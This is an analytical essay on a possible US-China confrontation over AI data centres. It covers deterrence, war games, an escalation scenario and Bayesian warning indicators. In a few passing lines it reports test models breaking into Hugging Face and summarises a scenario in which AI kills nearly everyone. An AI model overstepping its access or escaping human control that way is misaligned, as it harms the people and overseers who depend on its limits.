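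The two camps disagree mainly about how suddenly AI's effects will arrive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single breakthrough would let one country rule the rest. If he is right, a country that fell behind would have time to catch up and little reason to attack. But if using AI to improve AI gave one country a decisive lead within a few months, promises and stronger buildings would not reassure the losing side, which would fear the new AI itself more than an attack on its data centres. AI has already begun to speed up the development of new AI, but the resulting lead has not looked decisive so far.

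### Compute on allied territory

American companies are building data centres abroad as well as at home, and the campus in Abu Dhabi alone could reach five gigawatts. Most writing about MAIM nevertheless assumes that each side keeps its main data centres at home.

An attacker would gain little time by striking only the sites abroad. Suppose a US developer spreads a six-month training run over ten equal data centres, two of them in allied countries. If the attacker destroyed those two, the run would take seven and a half months. To delay the run much further, the attacker would have to strike the United States.

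Data centres abroad would be more useful to an attacker as a warning. By hitting one, China could show that it was serious without attacking American soil, and might hope for a weaker response from Washington. The host country could then suffer for a project it did not control and perhaps knew nothing about. Abu Dhabi would be a safer target than Frankfurt because no defence treaty covers it.

If an AI project's sites were spread over Germany, Japan and South Korea, an attacker that had to hit all three treaty allies to stop the project would bring at least three more countries into the dispute. But the project would also be easier to spy on, because a rival could recruit a technician or tap a cable in any of those countries.

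Host countries could make their data centres less worth attacking by forbidding fully automated AI research on their territory and letting inspectors from both sides check. American companies might respond by keeping their most advanced work at home and using the foreign sites to serve customers.

### When a state might attack first

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when a state might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). A state attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming more powerful later, and pre-emptively to beat an enemy that seems about to strike. Most of the sabotage that supporters of MAIM describe would be preventive, though they often call it pre-emptive.

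Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the factors that the RAND researchers consider most important:

- how leaders expect AGI to shift the balance of power
- how well the different kinds of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival, or extreme demands from it, will come anyway

The researchers expect the risk of attack to be highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first country to build AGI to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind can hope to catch up and is under less pressure to attack.

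The earlier version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* works through three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The later version reports the same result. Both find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI could attack more effectively and would have less to fear from retaliation.

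History supports the low overall estimate better than the point about monopolies. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly on atomic weapons. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, when neither country had nuclear weapons. If a nuclear arsenal deters this kind of attack, China and the United States are both fairly safe from it.

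RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI might make preventive action especially tempting, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

Clark points out that leaders are more likely to attack if they are convinced that AI will transform the world, so explaining AI's potential to governments could make war more likely. Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose chief executive publicly argues that AI has enormous strategic importance.

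The possibility of preventive strikes entered the policy debate in Washington in August 2026. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, urged the government to study whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military strikes could stop China from getting AGI first. An entry in an OECD database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes this as a proposal for strikes and reports that it was widely criticised as reckless. The headline overstates the report, which calls for planning. But Chinese officials may read the headline too, and a published American proposal to consider bombing data centres gives them a reason to protect theirs. According to RAND's analysis, an attack to stop China from getting AGI first would be the less likely kind of preventive attack.

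### Games and scenarios

Researchers have used role-playing games to explore a race to AGI, since nobody can observe one in advance. The longest-running is Intelligence Rising, which a group of AI researchers began developing in 2018. Players represent governments and technology companies, decide what to develop and how to treat their rivals, and face the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) covers 43 games over four years, drawing on an expert's structured interviews with the three senior facilitators. They reported that races tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises frequently changed the outcome.

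These findings are now mainly of historical interest, because the games took place before the events of 2026. The designers wanted both to explore possible futures and to make players more aware of catastrophic risks, and a game built for the second aim will tend to produce catastrophes. The evidence comes from three people who ran the games, so their expectations may have influenced what they remembered.

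RAND's exercises are narrower. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, a scenario RAND ran six times. The players acted as the president's most senior security advisers, with the National Security Advisor as chair. They received news of an AI crisis, worked out what it meant and recommended a response. RAND has used the same format for other crises in a series called Day After AGI. The exercises are good for learning which questions advisers can't answer and which options they think of first, but they can't show what a president would decide. They also can't show how Beijing would react, because the players are a team of Americans responding to a fixed crisis.

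In *Red Kraken*, a game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a bipartisan group played the United States and an AI agent played China. The agent was trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set in the summer of 2027, when China had effectively quarantined Taiwan and American intelligence saw signs of coming cyberattacks on the transport networks that the US military would need. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and airports. An AI opponent can play thousands of times, but the operations this one was trained on took place short of war. It may be a good guide to how China hacks a port but still predict poorly how Chinese leaders would behave if they feared losing Taiwan.

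*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a written story rather than a game. Lifland and his co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, China steals an advanced American model in early 2027, and the United States responds with cyberattacks. As America's lead grows, its officials draw up plans to bomb Chinese data centres, while Chinese leaders consider action against Taiwan. America's allies know little about what is happening. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the leading American project slows down and people keep control.

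The story clearly describes how theft, sabotage and military planning could follow from one another, but that doesn't make the sequence likely. A story with twenty events, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, has only a 12 per cent chance of happening as written.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight scenarios that differ in how centralised AGI development is and which countries gain from it. They include some in which the United States and its allies grow stronger, some in which their rivals do, and one in which war halts development. The scenarios are useful for checking whether a policy would make sense in several different futures. They aren't all equally likely, and the researchers don't claim that they are.

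None of the games was run enough times to estimate the chance of war precisely. If none of six runs ended in war, the true chance of war per run could still be as high as 39 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If none of 43 runs did, it could be nearly 7 per cent. Even these figures assume that a game resembles a real crisis, although players know that nobody will die. The games are therefore most useful for the surprises they produce, such as a move that nobody had planned for or an agreement that collapsed for an unexpected reason, and much less useful for estimating how likely war is.

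### From a burnt transformer to open conflict

Suppose the United States and China are in a bitter dispute over chip controls when a fire destroys the transformers beside an American company's AI data centre near Osaka.

1. The site loses power for months, but nobody dies and the company moves its customers to other regions. Japanese police open an arson investigation. Most incidents of this kind would end here, as the Baltic cable cases have so far.

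2. Investigators find payments that seem to come from a Chinese intelligence officer. A slow investigation would help to calm things down. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, almost three years passed before police arrested a suspect, and by then few people were calling for retaliation.

3. Tokyo and Washington discuss whether the fire was an armed attack. They could decide that it was a crime, then expel diplomats and impose sanctions. In 2018, after Russian agents poisoned a former spy in Salisbury, Britain and its allies expelled well over 100 Russian diplomats, and nobody used force.

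4. Washington decides that sanctions are too weak and secretly disables the cooling at a Chinese AI data centre. Beijing could treat the two sides as even. In June 2019 President Trump called off air strikes on Iran, which had shot down an American drone, and the United States reportedly launched a cyberattack instead. That exchange stopped there, though the attack on Abqaiq followed less than three months later.

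5. Chinese leaders believe that the cyberattack is the start of a campaign to cripple their AI for good. They fire missiles at a second American data centre in Japan and kill some of the staff. A private message from Washington explaining its limited aims might have prevented this. After the missiles land, the security treaty clearly applies, and an American president would find it very hard to do nothing.

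6. The United States bombs the launch sites in China. The two sides could still stop. When Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar in June 2025, it gave advance warning, no one was killed, and a ceasefire followed within about a day.

7. Each side expects more attacks and tries to destroy the other's satellites, air bases and ports before it loses its own. This is open war, and the data centres are now minor targets.

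If each step had a 30 per cent chance of leading to the next, the fire would have about a 0.07 per cent chance of ending in open war. If the chance at each step doubled to 60 per cent, the chance of war would be 4.7 per cent, or 64 times as high. Anything that makes every step more likely, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, is therefore more dangerous than a mistake at any single step.

Bad intelligence can also lead governments to skip slow investigations. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, describes a case that CNN reported. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle thinks this could have led to human extinction,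 though many more things would have had to go wrong. Still, the military was preparing to use force because of a false report, without anything like the years that the Nord Stream investigators took.

In the Osaka case, Japan would have the best chance to stop the escalation early. If it called the fire a crime and kept its evidence for a trial, the United States would struggle to justify retaliating on Japan's behalf. The United States could still retaliate on behalf of the American company, but it would risk a war that Japan, the ally it had promised to defend, did not want.

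## Indicators that a confrontation is forming

A fire in Osaka would lead to war only if several governments made bad decisions in a row. A government that saw a confrontation coming a year earlier could copy its data abroad, test a second AI model, and agree with its allies on what they would treat as an armed attack. To give governments that much notice, analysts look for indicators, which are observable events that are more likely when a confrontation is forming.

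Choosing indicators first requires a question with a clear answer, such as whether, by the end of 2028, the United States and China will both be demanding exclusivity from other states and using coercion or force against each other's AI assets.

### What makes a sign informative

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a confrontation is forming at 10 per cent, and then a sign appears. The analyst thinks the sign had a 60 per cent chance of appearing if a confrontation is forming and a 20 per cent chance if not. In 100 such situations, a confrontation would be forming in 10. The sign would appear in 6 of those and in 18 of the other 90. A confrontation would therefore be forming in 6 of the 24 situations with the sign, so the chance is now 25 per cent.

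The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 0.6/0.2 = 3, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3

which is 25 per cent again. A second sign with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the odds to 1/2, or 33 per cent.

The second step is valid only if the two signs have separate causes. After Iran's strikes in March 2026, AWS told customers to move their work out of the Gulf, and the UAE began to consider air defences for its data centres. An analyst who treated these as two signs would count the same war twice. If the second event was bound to follow the first whether or not a confrontation was forming, its ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 25 per cent.

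An alarming sign can also have a ratio close to 1. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) uses "diagnosticity" to mean how well evidence helps an analyst choose between explanations. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to list every plausible explanation before weighing the evidence, then to check each piece of evidence against all of them. Heuer favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, because most evidence fits several explanations.

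The grid below applies his method to four events of late 2026. Each entry is a judgement of how likely one event would be under one explanation.

| Event | Confrontation forming | Long rivalry without one | Settlement on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States restricts Chinese companies' remote use of American chips | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| The United States still licenses some AI chips for sale to China | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
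| The two governments agree on a channel for AI incidents | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| Asia-Pacific leaders adopt a joint text | Likely | Likely | Likely |

The chip rule received the most news coverage, but it is mainly evidence against a settlement. It is only weak evidence of a confrontation rather than a long rivalry, because the United States has been tightening chip controls since 2022 without a confrontation.

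American intelligence agencies began compiling lists of indicators around 1948, when they tried to work out what the Soviet Union would do before starting a war. Grabo, a warning analyst for three decades, describes their method in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she first wrote as a classified handbook in the 1970s. She draws indicators from logic, historical precedent, the rival's military doctrine, and its behaviour in recent crises. Crises that ended in fighting are the most useful because the preparations were undoubtedly real. The United States and China have never fought over AI, so indicators of such a conflict have to come mostly from logic.

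Grabo warns that even a major crisis may produce only a small fraction of the actions on a list, and that intelligence agencies will observe a still smaller fraction. Secrecy makes not seeing a sign less reassuring, but it does not weaken the evidence from a sign that analysts do see. If analysts knew that the sign in the example had not appeared, the ratio would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the chance that a confrontation is forming would fall from 10 to about 5 per cent. If they notice such events only half the time, their chance of seeing the sign is 30 per cent if a confrontation is forming and 10 per cent if not. The ratio is still 3 when they see the sign, but it is 0.7/0.9 when they don't, and the chance of a confrontation then falls only to about 8 per cent.

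### Twelve indicators

The thresholds and readings in the tables below are judgements. The thresholds are high so that ordinary rivalry does not cross them. The first four indicators are signs that blocs are hardening.

| Indicator | Threshold | Reading in December 2026 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion of a double member | The United States or China removes a state from its group for belonging to the other | Not crossed. Kazakhstan is still in both groups | The state broke an unrelated rule, for example by letting smugglers resell chips |
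| Binding obligations | Members ratify a treaty that requires them to deny the rival chips or to help a member under attack | Not crossed. Pax Silica's texts are not binding, and WAICO's published aims include neither duty | The treaty covers routine matters such as customs |
| Bans on the rival's models | Three or more third countries forbid private companies to use them | No public sign of this. Australia and Taiwan bar DeepSeek from government devices | Privacy law, which was Italy's reason for blocking DeepSeek's app in 2025 |
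| Access ranked by alliance | A published rule gives a group's members better access to chips or models than similar outsiders get | Partly. G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, now needs chip licences | Some states guard chips better than others |

An expulsion would be the most informative of these indicators, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 4, because Washington would have little to gain from it unless it wanted exclusivity. The draft letter telling states to choose is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of perhaps 1.3, because officials draft many letters they never send.

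Ranked access to chips has already produced one false alarm as an indicator. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that gave close allies nearly unrestricted access to chips and capped sales to most other countries. An analyst using this list would have judged that the threshold had been crossed, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later.

The next four indicators concern proxy contests.

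| Indicator | Threshold | Reading in December 2026 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed sponsorship of an attack | A court or two governments conclude that one AI power paid or armed people who damaged the other's AI site | Not crossed. The known Chinese operations against American data centres used fake accounts | Criminals or local opponents acted alone |
| Armed protection of data centres | A government stations troops or air defences at a commercial data centre in a country at peace | Not crossed. The UAE is considering air defences, but Iran has attacked it | Fear of terrorists or of a third state |
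| A run of unexplained damage | Three deliberate attacks in a year on one side's AI sites in third countries, with no ransom demand | No public reports of such a run | Copper thieves or protesters |
| Rival arms supplies in a mining country | The United States and China arm opposite sides in a state that produces a tenth of a mineral AI needs | Not crossed. In eastern Congo, Washington has mostly mediated | A government honours an arms contract that it signed before the fighting |

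Armed protection is the easiest of these indicators to misread. In the Gulf its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because states there would want air defences against Iran, which has been bombing data centres, whether or not a confrontation over AI was forming. An air defence battery beside a data centre near Sydney would be much stronger evidence, because Australia has no neighbour that poses this threat.

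The last four would suggest that a confrontation was close.

| Indicator | Threshold | Reading in December 2026 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden relocation of compute or staff | Two large cloud companies pull out of a country within a month for no commercial reason | Not crossed. AWS's advice to leave the Gulf in March was a response to Iran | A power shortage, a new tax or a local war |
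| General cut-off | A government halts all exports of chips, minerals or models to the rival or its partners for at least 90 days | Not crossed. The June order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days | A dangerous fault in one product |
| Defence guarantees for data centres | A treaty or formal guarantee names them | Partly. An American order on Qatar covers critical infrastructure in general | Lawyers update an old treaty |
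| Abnormal stockpiling | One side's purchases of chips, spare parts or minerals double within a quarter, far beyond its needs | No public sign of this. China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may buy | Companies buy early to avoid a tariff |

Stockpiling is on the list because Grabo's main lesson is that an extraordinary build-up of military capability is often the best evidence of a state's intentions. States rarely pay for a huge build-up they do not expect to use. This lesson is harder to apply to AI because companies are building data centres very quickly for ordinary commercial reasons. Spending that makes no commercial sense is therefore a better indicator. Chips lose value quickly, so a company that stored 50,000 new ones as spares would lose money every month. A government that asked for this would probably expect to lose its chip supplier.

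### What the Shenzhen meetings produced

Signs that no confrontation is forming should be assessed in the same way. The most prominent recent ones come from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting, which China hosted in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. APEC has 21 members, including the United States, China, Russia and Taiwan, and decides by consensus.

The leaders adopted a general declaration, the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook*, and a separate *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026). Pax Silica members such as Japan and South Korea therefore approved the same texts as WAICO members such as Vietnam and Brunei. This is weak evidence of harmony, because APEC leaders nearly always agree on something. They first failed to in 2018, because the United States and China disagreed about trade, and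 another failure would have been much more informative than this agreement.

The two presidents disagreed publicly about AI itself. Trump opposed global rules that could hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to deal with its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They had disagreed in much the same way at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

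Trump and Xi also met separately for about an hour on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

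According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement goes further than the promise Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government can check whether an officer on the other side really considered a strike before approving it. Nor would the agreement prevent a confrontation over AI assets like the Osaka case, in which people would approve every missile.

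The timing of the meeting is better evidence than its text. On Monday of that week, the US Commerce Department had announced new restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres, and its rule on remote use took effect on the day the presidents met. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Xi still met Trump, for the third time in 2026, when he could have cancelled or sent a deputy. Trump could have made the spying allegations the main subject, but Bessent said they did not come up.

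*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". If the calm depends on these two men, it is a poor guide to relations after Trump's term ends in January 2029. It may also be fragile before then, since analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test it.

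### American and Chinese talks on AI risk

The two governments have also been discussing AI risk directly. In September, their officials held talks on AI during trade consultations before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. During the visit, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

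ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese announcements side by side, and they differ slightly. The White House said both sides had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese State Council's version still uses the name "AI Dialogue". The two governments may still agree on substance, but the difference suggests that each wrote its announcement mainly for its own public.

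The channel still lacks basic details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. On 11 November, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

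Washington has also limited what the talks can lead to. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026).

A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a serious mistake. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. Washington could persuade Chinese officials to wait by quickly naming the model and offering the technical records. But the officials might not believe the message, because a government that had attacked would send the same one.

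Rivals can remain hostile after setting up such a channel. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, and the Cold War lasted another quarter of a century. A channel also helps only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A ratio of about 0.9 is therefore reasonable for the existence of the AI channel, which lowers the chance of a confrontation only slightly. If either government used the channel to report a real and embarrassing incident, 0.5 would be more reasonable.

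### Chip sales and pending measures

The United States still allows AI chip sales to China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that Chinese companies could buy under licence. This looks like strong evidence against a confrontation, because a government that expected to fight over AI within two years would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to train better models.

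Licences to sell H200s to China are a weaker signal if few chips are ordered, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chip supply. Washington gives up little by granting a licence that hardly anyone uses. If Beijing is discouraging purchases so that it can manage without American chips, it may be preparing for a cut-off, or it may simply want to support Huawei, which would be ordinary industrial policy. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, so in either case it would have to accept slower AI progress for some time.

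Rough numbers show how much depends on this one judgement. Suppose the November chip rule has a ratio of 1.3, the talks 0.9 and the H200 licences 0.7, and that the three are independent. Then

1/9 × 1.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.09

and the chance of a confrontation falls from 10 to about 8 per cent. An analyst who thinks the licences mean almost nothing might use 0.95 instead of 0.7, and would get 11 per cent. On either view, the events of November hardly change the estimate.

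The first test of these readings may come soon. The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. As part of the original truce, each side postponed a measure that would affect AI:

- China postponed its licence requirement for foreign-made magnets.
- The United States suspended a rule of September 2025 that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

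If the extended truce covers everything in the original, both measures could return after 10 January. If only one returned, it might be a bargaining move. If both returned and stayed in force for several months, each country would be disrupting production the other already had, and a confrontation would look much more likely.

Congress has its own bills, which will lapse unless they become law by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins. The three that the House or Senate took up in 2025 and 2026 would be informative to different degrees.

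| Bill | What it would do | What its passage would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing some machines already in Chinese chip factories | A lot, because the machines would eventually fail |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to include location verification | Something, because Washington would be building a tool for stricter control later |
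| Remote Access Security Act | Bring remote use of chips and software under export controls | Little, because the Commerce Department already restricts much of it through chip licences |

Analysts can also learn more about a president's plans from how he enforces a law than from the law itself. Members of Congress may vote for a tough bill because it is popular at home, and Trump could then grant waivers. Analysts would learn little from the addition of Moonshot to the American export blacklist, because it would continue an existing policy. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has been on the list since January 2025.

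States that refuse to choose sides are another sign that a confrontation is not forming, but so far a weak one. Washington has a particular reason to tolerate Kazakhstan's double membership, because American reactors use Kazakh uranium. A second double member without that leverage would be better evidence that Washington does not insist on exclusivity. Singapore would be a good test if it accepted China's invitation to join WAICO.

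### Signs that governments can fake

A government's statements can be weak evidence of its plans, because it can easily sound more hostile than it is to win a concession, or more peaceful than it is to surprise its rival. Suppose that governments with no plan for a confrontation make a certain threat 50 per cent of the time as a bluff, while governments that do plan one make it 60 per cent of the time. The threat is then only 1.2 times as likely to come from a government that plans a confrontation as from one that does not, so hearing it raises a 10 per cent chance of such a plan to about 12 per cent.

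Russia gave a false impression of calm before it invaded Ukraine. On 15 February 2022 it announced that some of its troops near the border were returning to base, and nine days later it attacked. American officials had reported that Russia was moving blood supplies towards the border. Blood keeps for only a few weeks and an army on exercise needs very little of it, so these movements were a better indicator of Russia's intentions than its public statements.

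By the same reasoning, the warm reception in Shenzhen is weak evidence about whether a confrontation is forming. Ng reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The gesture was unusual, but China gave up nothing by making it and could still restrict rare earths the next week. Moving a large training run from Abu Dhabi to Texas would be stronger evidence, because it is expensive and a company would not do it for show.

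Companies and insurers are useful to watch because they risk their own money. An insurer that doubled the price of war cover for data centres in Japan would lose business if it had misjudged the risk. But insurers and cloud companies also listen to government briefings. If Washington warned all of them on the same day, their reactions would count as a single indicator because they shared a cause, and Washington might have given the warning partly to frighten Beijing.

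A state can also hide a real sign among false ones. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and many analysts mistook its final preparations for another exercise. In *Combating Surprise*, Batchelder quotes an American post-mortem that called the intelligence analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". An AI supplier could similarly suspend a partner's access to a model for "maintenance" several times a year. If it then cut off access permanently, the partner might wait days before looking for a substitute.

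### Signs that arrive too late

Grabo warns against reading the three groups of indicators as stages that begin with hardening blocs and end with relocated chips. American agencies once divided their lists into long-range, intermediate and short-range signs, but mostly stopped because real crises did not follow that order. In 1968 some Soviet units reached the Czechoslovak border in early May, as if an invasion were days away, but did not cross it for more than three months. In 1956 the Soviet Union completed all its preparations against Hungary within a few days.

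AI could make the final warning even shorter. Anthropic's models went offline within seven hours of the June order, so a foreign ministry that waited for a cut-off before testing a backup would have had almost no time. Because the strong signs may come too late to act on, a government should take cheap precautions, such as testing an open-weight model, in response to the early signs, which are weak but leave enough time. It should keep expensive precautions, such as moving a data centre, for stronger evidence.

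Attribution is usually the slowest indicator to appear. If investigators took as long over a burnt data centre as they did over Nord Stream, they might identify the sponsor only after the confrontation had ended. The pattern of attacks can provide earlier hints. If saboteurs in Poland, Japan and Malaysia all attacked the same model of transformer within two months, analysts could infer that the attacks probably had a common organiser before the police had caught anyone.

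A good warning can also look wrong afterwards. In October 1962 the United States was ready to attack Soviet missile bases in Cuba, but did not need to once the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. Grabo argues that an analyst who had predicted an attack would still have been right about American intentions. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) likewise rejects simply dividing warnings into successes and failures. If governments took the signs of a confrontation over AI seriously and negotiated, they might prevent it, and their analysts would then appear to have exaggerated the danger.

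### Forecasts and indices

Several public sources already track parts of the list, though nobody designed any of them for a confrontation over AI.

- The Geopolitical Risk Index, by the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, measures the share of articles in ten newspapers that discuss wars, terrorism and international tension. It separates threats from actual events.
- ACLED, a project that collects data on conflicts, records attacks and protests by date, place and participants, so it could help to reveal a run of damage to data centres.
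- Global Trade Alert records new trade restrictions, including export bans on minerals and chips.
- Epoch AI's capabilities index shows how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, which affects how much each side fears the other.

A single chip rule can lead to hundreds of articles, so the newspaper index may jump after only one event. ACLED relies largely on published reports, so it will miss sabotage that a company passes off as a power cut.

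Forecasting websites such as Metaculus ask more direct questions, for example whether China will invade Taiwan by a given year. A good question has a deadline and a source that can settle it. Three questions based on the list could be:

- Will the State Department announce before 2028 that it has removed a country from Pax Silica for belonging to WAICO?
- Will the United States stop licensing H200 sales to China for 90 days in a row before 2028?
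- Will either government confirm before 2028 that it has used the AI incident channel to report a real incident?

A "yes" to the third question should make a confrontation look less likely, so including that question makes the list less biased towards bad news.

Questions like these also test forecasters better than a single question about confrontation. Forecasting sites often use the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If no confrontation happens, a forecaster who said 1 per cent scores 0.0001 and one who said 3 per cent scores 0.0009, which is almost the same even though the second forecaster thought a confrontation was three times as likely. Dozens of smaller questions would show much sooner which of them judges these events better.

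Forecasters could also help to replace the invented likelihood ratios. A forecasting site could ask for the chance of a confrontation by the end of 2028, and then for the chance if Washington expelled a double member from Pax Silica. Answers of 10 and 25 per cent would imply a likelihood ratio of 3. If the answers were 10 and 11 per cent, forecasters would see little significance in an expulsion, and analysts should probably drop it from the list of indicators.
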